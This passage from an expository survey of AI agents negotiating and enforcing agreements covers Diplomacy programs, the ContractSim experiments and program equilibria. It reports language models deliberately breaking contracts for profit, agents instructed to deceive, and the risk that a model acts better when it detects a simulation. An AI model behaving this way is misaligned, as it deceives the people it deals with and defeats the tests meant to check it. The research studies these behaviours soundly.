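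Contracts over points, by contrast, were often one-sided. In 39% of them on these boards, only one player received anything from the other, and for the two Qwen models the figure was 74%. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding all 20 points for helping Blue and settled for 18, giving nothing in return. Red gained a net 7.4 points on average in contracts where it used ultimatums.

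Red also needed to know how strong its position was. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red gained a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. Contracts over points therefore seem to reflect bargaining power more closely, while contracts over squares tend towards equal numbers whether or not an equal split makes sense. Points are also easier to compare than routes across a board, so the models may simply have found good deals easier to spot.

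#### When the agents are different models

Most of these games paired a model with itself and ran once per board. The study also paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where neither could finish alone. Without a contract, Qwen as Red kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 as Blue kept 34 of 43. Qwen scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With a contract in code, their averages rose to 65.2 and 48.5. Although Qwen had profited from breaking its promises, it did better when it couldn't break them, because it could then reach the goal more often with GPT-4.1's help.

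## Agents that break agreements and how others can respond

When nobody enforces an agreement, each agent decides whether to keep it every time a promise comes due. If one agent breaks the agreement, the other can't force it to comply but can treat it differently afterwards. Expecting this may be enough to keep an agent honest.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. The players negotiate before each turn, then all move at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so players gain by coordinating. But the rules let anyone agree to one move and then make a different one. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took programs that had learned to play without talking and gave them two protocols for making deals about the next turn.

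- **Mutual Proposal:** each pair of players has one possible contract, a promise of peace. Neither may enter the other's territory or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose:** each player may offer every other player one contract, which lists exactly what all their units will do next turn. Each player then picks one contract from those it made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same one.

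A player has at least 10²¹ legal moves per turn, so the programs can't check every possible deal. Instead, a program samples likely moves for all seven players, works out the resulting positions, and uses a trained network to estimate each player's chance of winning from those positions. It proposes a peace contract if its own estimated chance is higher with the deal than without it.

For Propose-Choose, the program combines promising moves of its own with promising moves of its partner and ranks the combinations by the Nash product, measuring each player's gain as the rise in its chance of winning. A player that turns down one partner can sign with another, so the program also simulates the other negotiations to estimate each player's disagreement payoff. It replaces each estimate with the value of the best deal that player could get elsewhere, and repeats this several times.

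In the first experiments, the programs always kept their contracts, and negotiators won up to 2.5 times as often as silent players under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The difference is plausible because a promise of peace under Mutual Proposal only prevents attacks, while the full list of moves in a Propose-Choose contract lets two players plan an attack together.

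### What cheating earns

Kramár and colleagues then added players that negotiated like the others but could break their agreements. Such a player assumed its partner would comply, looked for its own best move, and broke the contract whenever that move was better than complying. These players won two to three times as often as those that kept their contracts. Cheating was easy because the victims kept signing contracts with players that had just cheated them.

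One defence is to stop dealing with a cheat for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the cheats' advantage, although they could still have one when few players used this defence. A stronger defence is to punish the cheat by choosing moves that maximise the victim's own chance of winning minus the cheat's. For example, the victim will accept a fall in its own chance from 15% to 12% if the same move lowers the cheat's chance by more than 3 percentage points. When most players were punishers, the cheats won less often than the punishers.

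Those cheats broke a contract whenever they saw even a slight gain, so they provoked punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a more patient cheat, the learned deviator. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach rises above one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate falls below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds in games against six punishers.

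| Learned deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins, compared with a punisher | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The learned deviator has only a tiny advantage over the punishers. If every game has one winner, it wins about 14.5% of games under Mutual Proposal, and each punisher wins about 14.3%. Punishment therefore mostly worked as intended. But the share of contracts the deviator keeps makes it look more trustworthy than it is, because it breaks them when it matters most. It won more than half of the games in which it cheated, partly because it cheated when its rivals were already weak.

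Punishment deters cheating because the agent would lose future gains, so it deters less as the end of the interaction approaches. The earlier argument about repeated games with a known last round relies on the same reasoning.

### Why a victim might not punish

An agent that punishes a cheater gives up some of its own chance of winning. In Diplomacy, only the victim that punishes takes this loss, but every other player benefits when the cheater gets weaker. While everyone complies, punishers lose nothing because they never have to act. Once some players cheat, a player that doesn't punish can do better than one that does.

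Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium. Some of them could gain a little if they cheated or stopped punishing cheats, so agents that kept learning might gradually become less cooperative. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents could help, since a cheat would then have more to lose.

Another weakness appears when the agents can talk after a breach. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round, grim trigger gives each agent an expected payoff of 10 as long as both cooperate. If A defects, both are then supposed to defect forever, which is worth 5 to each.

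B now has a reason to forgive A, because both would gain 5 by starting again. If A expects this, defecting brings 3 in the current round and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the renewed cooperation, for a total of 11, compared with 10 from being honest. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to cooperate in the first place. Grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium because neither agent can gain by departing from it alone, but both can gain by abandoning the punishment together.

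### Punishments that both sides won't cancel

In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a stricter test. It compares what each agent expects to get from then on in every situation an equilibrium could lead to, including those that follow a breach. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these situations is worse for both agents than another. Grim trigger fails because (5, 5) is worse for both than (10, 10).

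Defecting in every round passes this weak test because it offers only one prospect, so there is nothing to compare it with. Farrell and Maskin therefore also defined a strong version, which compares each prospect with those of every other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

Cooperation can pass both tests if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after A defects, A has to cooperate for one round while B defects. The two then go back to cooperating. If A refuses, the punishment carries over to the next round.

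| Situation | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| After A defects, grim trigger | 5 | 5 |
| After A defects, A makes amends | 8 | 11 |

B gets 3 while A makes amends, so it won't agree to skip the round. A accepts the round because accepting brings 8 in total, while refusing brings 1 now and 0.8 × 8 later, or 7.4. The threat is also large enough to deter A from defecting in the first place, since that would bring 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, less than the 10 from continued cooperation. No other way of playing would give both agents more than these payoffs of 8 for A and 11 for B, so the arrangement passes the strong test too. Like grim trigger, it works whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

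Making amends also limits the damage from accidents. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of defecting by mistake in any cooperative round, makes no mistakes during the punishment, and ignores rounds in which both slip. Grim trigger is then worth about 8.4 to each agent, and making amends about 9.6. Under tit-for-tat, each agent copies its partner's last move, so after one slip the two take turns defecting. This is worth 6.7 to one agent and 8.3 to the other, and both would rather stop.

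In ordinary trade, the equivalent is compensation. Suppose the seller and buyer from the price example trade repeatedly at 70, again with an 80% chance of another sale, so each expects 150 in total. If the buyer takes the good without paying, the seller could refuse to trade again, but both would then lose 150, so they would want to reconsider. Instead, the seller can demand compensation before the next sale.

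Cheating gains the buyer 70 now, so the compensation has to be at least 70/0.8 = 87.5 to deter it. The buyer will pay up to 150, because that is what renewed trade is worth to it. Any amount in between deters the breach, lets trade continue and gives the seller no reason to waive the compensation. A protocol could include such an amount in the agreement, so that the agents would not have to negotiate again after a breach, when they trust each other least.

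Compensation requires the cheating agent to have something to offer and a relationship worth saving. The agents that cheated in Diplomacy had neither in the last few turns. Punishing a cheat for the rest of the game would probably also fail Farrell and Maskin's test, because the cheat and its victim could often both gain by making peace at the expense of the other five players. The programs kept punishing only because their designers gave them no way to stop.

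### Three ways to perform a contract

Business contracts usually last longer than the one-turn contracts in Diplomacy, and an honest agent can fail to meet them through bad luck, which can't happen in Diplomacy. Sajja and Zimmermann built ContractSim, the test suite used in the catering experiment described earlier, to study contracts of this kind. The customer has $200 to spend on pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks, with payments due in odd weeks and deliveries in even weeks. The supplier buys ingredients whose prices vary, and some of them may spoil or never arrive. Both sides see every payment and delivery, but only the supplier sees what it pays for ingredients and what it has in stock.

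Sajja and Zimmermann treat a contract as a limit on what the agents may do, and define three ways to behave under it:

- The **rational complier** earns as much as it can within the terms. As the supplier, it plans its orders backwards from the last delivery and picks the most profitable plan with at least a 95% chance of meeting the contract. If no plan is that safe, it picks the safest.
- The **rational exploiter** does whatever pays best against a complier. As the supplier, it takes the payments and delivers nothing. As the customer, it pays nothing.
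- The **rational conditional complier** behaves like the complier until it sees a breach, and then stops paying or delivering.

When facing an exploiter, a customer that keeps paying despite missed deliveries ends up with 54.6 on average, while one that stops after the first missed delivery ends up with 143.7. A customer that never signed would still have its 200.

The table shows how three language models did with a conditional complier as their partner. The customer's payoff is the value of its meals plus any money left over. The breach rates count only games in which the model broke the contract first.

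| Agent | Payoff as customer | Breaches as customer | Profit as supplier | Breaches as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 27% | 53.9 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 44% | 40.7 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 90% | 54.7 | 29% |
| Conditional complier | 343.8 | 0% | 49.0 | 3% |

As customers, the models that cheated more earned more. Another language model read the agents' reasoning and judged that, averaged over the three models, 94% of customers' first breaches and 56% of suppliers' were deliberate. Unlike the other two models, Gemini mostly meant to comply as a supplier but planned badly. In one game, Claude delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. It then worked out that losing the payment would cost less than doing the work, and stopped delivering.

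The models were better at protecting themselves. When an exploiter cheated them, they stopped complying in 89.5% to 100% of games. When playing the supplier, Claude was the slowest to react and lost an average of 19.6 on ingredients before it stopped complying.

### Why the threat to stop wasn't enough

A conditional complier can respond to cheating only by withholding whatever it still owes. This works well against a customer that never pays, because that customer keeps its 200 but gets no food, while an honest one ends up with 343.8. Once the supplier has delivered all the food, however, it has nothing left to withhold, and this is when GPT-5.6 Sol typically cheated.

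The threat to stop paying also fails against a supplier that cheats from the start. A supplier that takes the first payment and delivers nothing earns 56.3 on average, while an honest one earns 49.0. The difference could be chance, but the threat clearly isn't deterring anyone, because the first payment is too large compared with the profit from the whole contract. A smaller first payment would help, but the supplier may need the money to buy ingredients, and any payment moved to the end gives the customer more to withhold.

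Smaller steps reduce both temptations. Suppose the seller and buyer split their sale, priced at 70, into ten lots. Each lot costs the seller 4, is worth 10 to the buyer and sells for 7. The seller ships one lot at a time and waits for payment before shipping the next. The buyer can still skip the last payment, but it can steal at most 7. If the seller won't deal with a cheat again, the buyer stays honest as long as the chance of another full order is at least 19%, compared with 70% for a single delivery.

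Sajja and Zimmermann give the general condition for repetition to work. If *T* is an agent's payoff from cheating an honest partner, *R* its payoff when both comply and *P* its payoff when both cheat, the chance of another contract must be at least

(*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

for each agent. The earlier thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma and the repeated sale are cases of this formula. The proof relies on grim trigger and on both sides detecting every breach, so it is open to the objection about renegotiation. Compensation answers that objection here without raising the threshold.

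They also argue that compliance can be rational even without future dealings, if an agent sticks to its plans and its partner can foresee them. A seller that knows the buyer won't pay will refuse the deal, so the buyer does better to plan on paying. But this deters only breaches that would leave the victim worse off than no deal. If the buyer plans to pay 50 of the agreed 70, the seller still gains 10 and should accept. The price is then effectively 50, and the agreement to pay 70 does little to constrain the buyer.

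### Telling the agents to comply

In their main experiment, Sajja and Zimmermann told the models to maximise their own payoff. They repeated it with one extra instruction at a time. In one version, they told the model not to be the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it wouldn't have to. In another, they told it that the game would repeat and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. With instructions like these, the models broke the contract first in only 2.8% to 13.1% of games.

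Honesty reduced the models' earnings. When they were given both instructions, their payoffs as customers fell towards the conditional complier's, and their profits as suppliers fell well below the complier's. Gemini still did better than the conditional complier as a customer, but only because it kept cheating. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has little reason to add such an instruction. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that real institutions will have to provide the incentive to be honest.

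The experiment gives limited evidence on how well such institutions would work. The repeated game was only a sentence in the prompt, and no later contract depended on what the model did. The result shows that models respond to being told about future dealings, but a model might stop responding if it learned from experience that the future contracts never came.

How a task is described also affects how often models cheat. When Sajja and Zimmermann presented a catering problem as an AI hosting contract, with every sum of money 1,000 times larger, Claude's breach rate rose from 32% to 57% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58% to 70%. These figures cover both roles and all three kinds of partner. The underlying problem was the same, so a low breach rate in one setting is weak evidence of honesty in another.

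### Contracts that leave out bad luck

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what the agents should do in some situation that could arise. It is contingent if the obligations depend on what happens. A catering contract that only lists weekly deliveries is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a week in which the tomatoes spoil. ContractSim recognises four clauses that could fill such gaps:

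- **Substitution:** the supplier may replace missing dishes with others of equal value.
- **Payment deduction:** the customer takes the value of the missing dishes off its next payment.
- **Rollover:** the supplier may deliver the missing dishes in the next production week.
- **Termination:** a breach ends the contract.

Suppose a supplier has a 10% chance of falling short in each of five production weeks, however honest it is. Without a rollover clause, it has only a 59% chance of completing the contract without a breach, so a conditional complier would stop paying an honest supplier in 41% of contracts. A rollover clause could let the supplier make up a late delivery the following week, but not allow two late weeks in a row or a late final week. This would raise the chance of completing the contract to about 87%, assuming a double delivery is no harder than a single one.

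The language models never wrote such clauses unless the experimenters suggested it. This hardly mattered when little could go wrong, and every pairing of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. Of the nine pairings, only three did so in one of the two most uncertain environments, and seven in the other. Across all environments, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal, and only 77% gave a competent supplier a 95% chance of complying.

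A simple program that made concessions on a schedule reached good contracts even under high uncertainty, without either side revealing its private information. Sajja and Zimmermann's comparison favors the program, because they compare only its best contracts from many runs with the models' averages. But the program's results still show that negotiators didn't need much intelligence to reach good contracts.

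Prompting the models to consider contingencies led them to add clauses, but the contracts became hardly any safer or more complete. The models breached about as often when contracts had more clauses. Their breach rate also stayed about the same as the chance of being able to comply rose from 55% to 95%. This makes sense if most breaches are deliberate, because a clause that excuses bad luck protects honest agents from undeserved punishment without giving dishonest ones a new reason to comply.

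A badly chosen contract clause can make cheating easier. If the contract excuses any shortfall caused by spoilage, the supplier can blame spoilage whenever it delivers too little, because the customer can't inspect the stock. Deducting from the payment avoids this problem because the deduction depends only on what arrived, which both sides can see, so the supplier gains nothing by inventing an excuse.

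### Seeing a breach

An agent has to recognise a breach before it can respond to it. This was easy in Kramár and colleagues' experiments, because each contract was a list of permitted moves and every player saw the moves. Promises in ordinary language are harder to check. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues studied 24 games of Diplomacy between people and Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in English. The players marked which messages they sent were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

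People sent each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients caught five of them. The recipients also suspected 157 messages that the sender had not marked as lies. People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, but an automated check found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These rates are rough, because only about half of the breaches the check flagged were real. Still, a player that retaliated on suspicion would have punished honest partners far more often than liars, and Cicero more often than people.

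Clear terms reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. ContractSim's contracts stated every price, quantity and payment, but the models still misread some of them. Misreadings accounted for 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's classified breaches as a supplier, and an average of 6% of the customers' breaches across the three models. An agent that breaches a contract by misreading it will treat its partner's response as an unprovoked breach and may respond in kind.

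The protocol can prevent much of this by keeping a shared record of what each agent owes and has done, and by warning an agent when an action it plans would break the contract. A short program could do this for the catering contract by comparing each payment and delivery with the schedule, applying any deduction or rollover, and reporting whether the contract is still in force. It wouldn't need the power to move money or punish anyone. Both agents would then respond to the same breach, and neither could pass off a deliberate one as a misunderstanding.

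## Agents that can read each other's decision programs

A shared record of breaches helps only after an agent has broken its word. Unlike people, software agents can also read each other's decision programs before either one acts.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

A computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) builds a game on this double role, which he traces to the mathematician John von Neumann. Each player submits a program instead of an action. The programs can read each other's text, and their outputs are the players' actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of submitting programs.

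For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets a payoff of 2. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The agents meet only once, and nobody has to punish B afterwards because A's program already responds to B's program during that meeting.

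Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. Such programs can therefore hold agents to a very uneven agreement as easily as to a fair one. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can guarantee itself 1, two programs could have A cooperate every time and B only 60% of the time, which gives A 1.2 and B 2.4. A would still submit its program, because any other program would get it at most 1.

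This kind of cooperation is fragile because it depends on comparing the programs' texts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single added comment can break it. The two programs would still behave identically towards everyone else, but they would defect against each other. Developers who work separately would have to agree on every character in advance. They could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it could include only programs that somebody had already thought of.

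### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) has programs search for proofs instead of comparing texts. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate back, so nobody can exploit it.

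A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Without the theorem, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. If C has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true".
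2. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
3. C therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The proof of the second step uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then C is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove C. By step 1, C is true. This argument shows that if L is provable, then C is true, which is what L states. So L is provable, and C follows. There is no matching argument for defection, because the programs act only on proofs of cooperation.

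Two FairBots can cooperate even if their developers used different programming languages or, within limits, different proof systems. A real program can't search forever, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this extra test, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass it. The test requires a slightly stronger proof system than FairBot's. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. That requires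 assuming that FairBot's proof system is consistent, which the system can't prove about itself.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues don't claim that rational agents will cooperate in practice. Their setting assumes that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability, and the search for proofs could take impossibly long.

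### Cooperating by simulation

Running a program is easier than proving theorems about it. But if each program starts by running the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies that program's action.

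When two copies of this program meet, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on until one run cooperates without running the other program. Every earlier run copies that result, so both agents always cooperate. If *e*, the chance that a run ends the chain this way, is 5%, the chain is 20 runs long on average.

To see whether B could do better with a different program, suppose that B's program cooperates with probability *x* whenever it faces Oesterheld's. A's program then cooperates with probability

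*y* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*

In this prisoner's dilemma, B gains 2 whenever A cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates itself, compared with the 1 it gets if both defect. B's expected payoff is therefore

1 + 2*y* − *x* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*

B's expected payoff rises with *x* whenever *e* is below 1/2, so B does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. If *e* is 5%, always defecting would give B only 1.1.

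Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player. The threshold fits this comparison because the chance of another simulation, 1 − *e*, plays the same role as the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which had to be at least 50% for cooperation.

The calculation assumes that B's program can't tell a simulation from the real decision. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in reality and get 3. Lowering *e* from 5% to 1% cuts a constant defector's gain from 0.1 to 0.02, but makes the average chain five times as long.

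Simulation is much less fragile than text comparison because it responds only to what the other program does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that Oesterheld's program even cooperates with proof-based ones. Simulation may also suit AI systems better than proofs do. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program can still run the network. They also note that Oesterheld's method doesn't extend to all games.

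### Making clashes cheaper

Agents that can read each other's programs can still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Suppose each assistant thinks the other's program will probably give way to an unconditional demand. As in a commitment race, each then binds itself by submitting a program that always demands its owner's favourite slot, and the owners don't meet.

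Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. The agents make the same demands as before, but agree in advance to replace the result of a clash with something better for both. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. The improvement is safe because it doesn't depend on predicting what the agents will demand.

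Suppose the buyer and seller in the price example end up in a lawsuit when their demands clash, which costs each of them 10. If a clash happens with probability 0.2, each expects to lose 2. If they agree to walk away from a clash instead, each gets 0 when one happens, so each gains 2 in expectation. Nothing changes in the other 80% of cases.

One objection is that agents may make bolder demands when clashes do less harm. This can leave both worse off than if a clash led to the lawsuit, as in the earlier game of Chicken, where each agent can commit to getting 45 of the 60. With the lawsuit, each agent commits 37.5% of the time in the equilibrium where neither sees the other's choice. They clash 14% of the time, and each averages 24.4. If they know that they will walk away instead and choose afresh, they are back in the original game, where they clash 25% of the time and each averages 22.5.

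The gain is therefore certain only if the agents keep choosing as before. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, owners can arrange this by instructing their agents to treat walking away as if it meant a loss of 10. The agents then face the same choice as before, while the owners avoid the real loss. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the underlying assumption formally: agents play two games the same way if the games have the same structure after actions that are never worth choosing are removed. Each owner must also be able to check the other's instructions. Otherwise, an owner could secretly let its own agent take advantage of the smaller loss.

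DiGiovanni and colleagues drop the assumption about instructions and study agents that maximise expected utility given their beliefs about the other agent's program. A program can combine a default with a renegotiation clause. If both programs have such a clause, they compute what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both clauses specify the same better outcome, the agents take that outcome. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

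Adding a clause to its default program never leaves an agent worse off if the other program responds exactly as it would have to the default alone. The clause then either has no effect or leads to an outcome at least as good for both agents. The argument fails if the other program raises its demand when it detects a clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this reaction implausible because a program with a clause treats programs without one just as its default would.

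I don't think this fully answers the objection. The result compares a program with the same program plus a clause, so it doesn't show that a developer who expects clauses will choose the same default as one who doesn't. The figures for Chicken suggest that a developer who expects clauses might choose a bolder default. The reply is most convincing where demands are set by something like a pricing policy that a company applies to all its customers, and least convincing where developers adjust each demand to how bad a clash would be.

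#### Agreeing on the replacement

The agents could also fight over which better outcome should replace the clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several acceptable outcomes, depending on what it reads in the other program. The agents then choose an efficient outcome that appears on both lists. Under similar assumptions about how others react, they prove that each agent is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee both agents at least their lowest payoffs among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each owner, so the owners at least meet in slot 3.

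Suppose assistant 1 lists slot 1 and adds slot 3 as a fallback. Both slots are worth 1 to assistant 2's owner, so assistant 2 gains nothing by leaving slot 1 off its own list. If assistant 1 also listed a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, assistant 2 would have a reason to reject slot 1 and hold out for the toss, because the toss is worth 2 to each owner. The guarantee therefore extends only as far as slot 3.

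In the price example, if the agents can choose only prices from 40 to 100, an efficient deal can leave either agent with a gain of 0. The guarantee then ensures that they avoid the lawsuit, but they may still fail to make the sale.

Protocol designers can use the same kind of comparison. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that designers can sometimes show that one set of rules leads to better outcomes than another without predicting which equilibrium the agents will play under either.

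### Disclosing secrets on condition

An agent that can prove its private information may still keep it hidden because the other side could use it against the agent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing how strong country 2's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't risk an attack while either place is equally likely to be the weak point, but it would attack if it knew which one was. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and they fight.

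Conditional disclosure removes this danger. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program, after learning the information, will propose a split that reflects the true balance of strength and will not attack the weak point. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each agent expects at least as much as it would get if the others withheld their information from it and acted to minimize its payoff.

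The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers agents that can lie about their values, and here an agent can only reveal the truth or nothing. In the earlier sealed-bid example, a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer with a value of 65 both shaded their offers and missed a sale. Their programs could instead each reveal the true number on condition that the other does the same and accepts the midpoint. They would then trade at 52.50, and each would gain 12.50.

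If each program waits for the other to disclose, they are back to the endless loop. Di Giovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's solution. With a small probability *e*, a program discloses and cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it runs the others to check that they would do so. A shared random signal makes all honest programs stop at the same level of simulation, and it hides the level so that a program can't tell whether its output is the real decision. A cheat can profit from the unconditional disclosures, but by no more than

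*u* × (1/(1 − *e*)² − 1)

where *u* is the highest payoff any agent can get. If *u* is 60 and *e* is 1%, the limit is about 1.2.

In practice, the code might reveal the secret. If the buyer's program contains the number 65, the seller can read it before any condition applies. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that developers keep private data separate from the code they show. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a sealed environment that passes on only what the agents agreed to disclose and deletes the rest. This resembles the secure hardware described earlier, except that disclosure depends on the other agent's code.

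### Programs that language models read and write

Most of this research is theoretical, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can take part in such games. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

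The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they replaced all names with meaningless strings. Weaker models depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Mistral Small, for example, scored 40% on the original code without it and 80% with it. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

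An accuracy of 88% would be enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Suppose A cooperates if it judges B's program to be cooperative, and is right 88% of the time whichever kind of program B submits. B then gets 1.76 on average by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. B does better by cooperating as long as A's accuracy is above 75%. But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and their programmers weren't trying to mislead anyone, whereas B could write a program designed to look cooperative. A's task is also harder than the one tested, because A must predict how B's program will respond to A's own code.

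In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match, each agent could read the other's last program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other during play. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin game in which a player gets 1 for each coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever the other player takes one.

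Payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. In a simulated selection process, the pure payoff-maximisers came to dominate in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive agents. Reading each other's code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperative agents would prevail.

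The programs analysed their opponent's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly turned into versions of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. Much of the cooperation could therefore have come from repetition, which works without readable programs. A one-shot game would be a better test of Tennenholtz's idea. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to settle on cooperation.

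### How readable present systems are

A company could, in principle, hand over its language model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The weights are a file in Tennenholtz's sense, but nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads a ten-line program. The other side could run the model instead, at some expense, but the model might infer from its input that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would in the real negotiation. Di Giovanni and Clifton conclude that present AI systems lack the transparency and commitment abilities their theory needs. They add that agents from separate developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

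A language-model agent could instead write or choose a short program to make the decision for it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment. Both sides can read such a program, but each must also know that the other will run it. A shared computer or attested hardware could ensure this by running both programs and carrying out the results, so neither agent could back out after showing its code.

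Under such an arrangement, even Tennenholtz's fragile program becomes practical. The marketplace can publish one standard text, and any agent that wants to cooperate submits it unchanged. This works much like the mediator described earlier. It suits decisions that fit into a few lines of code, such as whether to cooperate or which price to accept. A catering contract that covers spoiled ingredients and late deliveries would need a much longer program, which would be harder for the other side to check.

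## Negotiation among more than two parties

When three or more agents negotiate, some of them can make a deal without the rest, which is impossible with only two. Those left out may benefit from the deal without contributing to it. If the rules require everyone to agree, a single agent can block a deal that all the others want.

Suppose three agents can divide 60 and any two of them can decide the division. If agents 1 and 2 agree on 30 each, agent 3 can offer 35 to agent 2 and keep 25. Agent 1 can then outbid agent 3, and so on. A division is stable only if every pair gets at least 60 between them, since otherwise that pair could do better on its own. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 180. That sum counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 90, but they have only 60. The core of a game is the set of outcomes that no subgroup can improve on by itself,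 and in this game it is empty.

### Ten parties and a shared benefit

Leaving a deal can also be tempting when its benefits reach everyone. Suppose ten parties can each cut their emissions. Each cut takes 5.5 from the party that makes it and gives 1 to each of the ten, including that party. A party that cuts alone loses a net 4.5, so none does. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, or 45 in total. This is a larger version of the public goods game in CoopEval.

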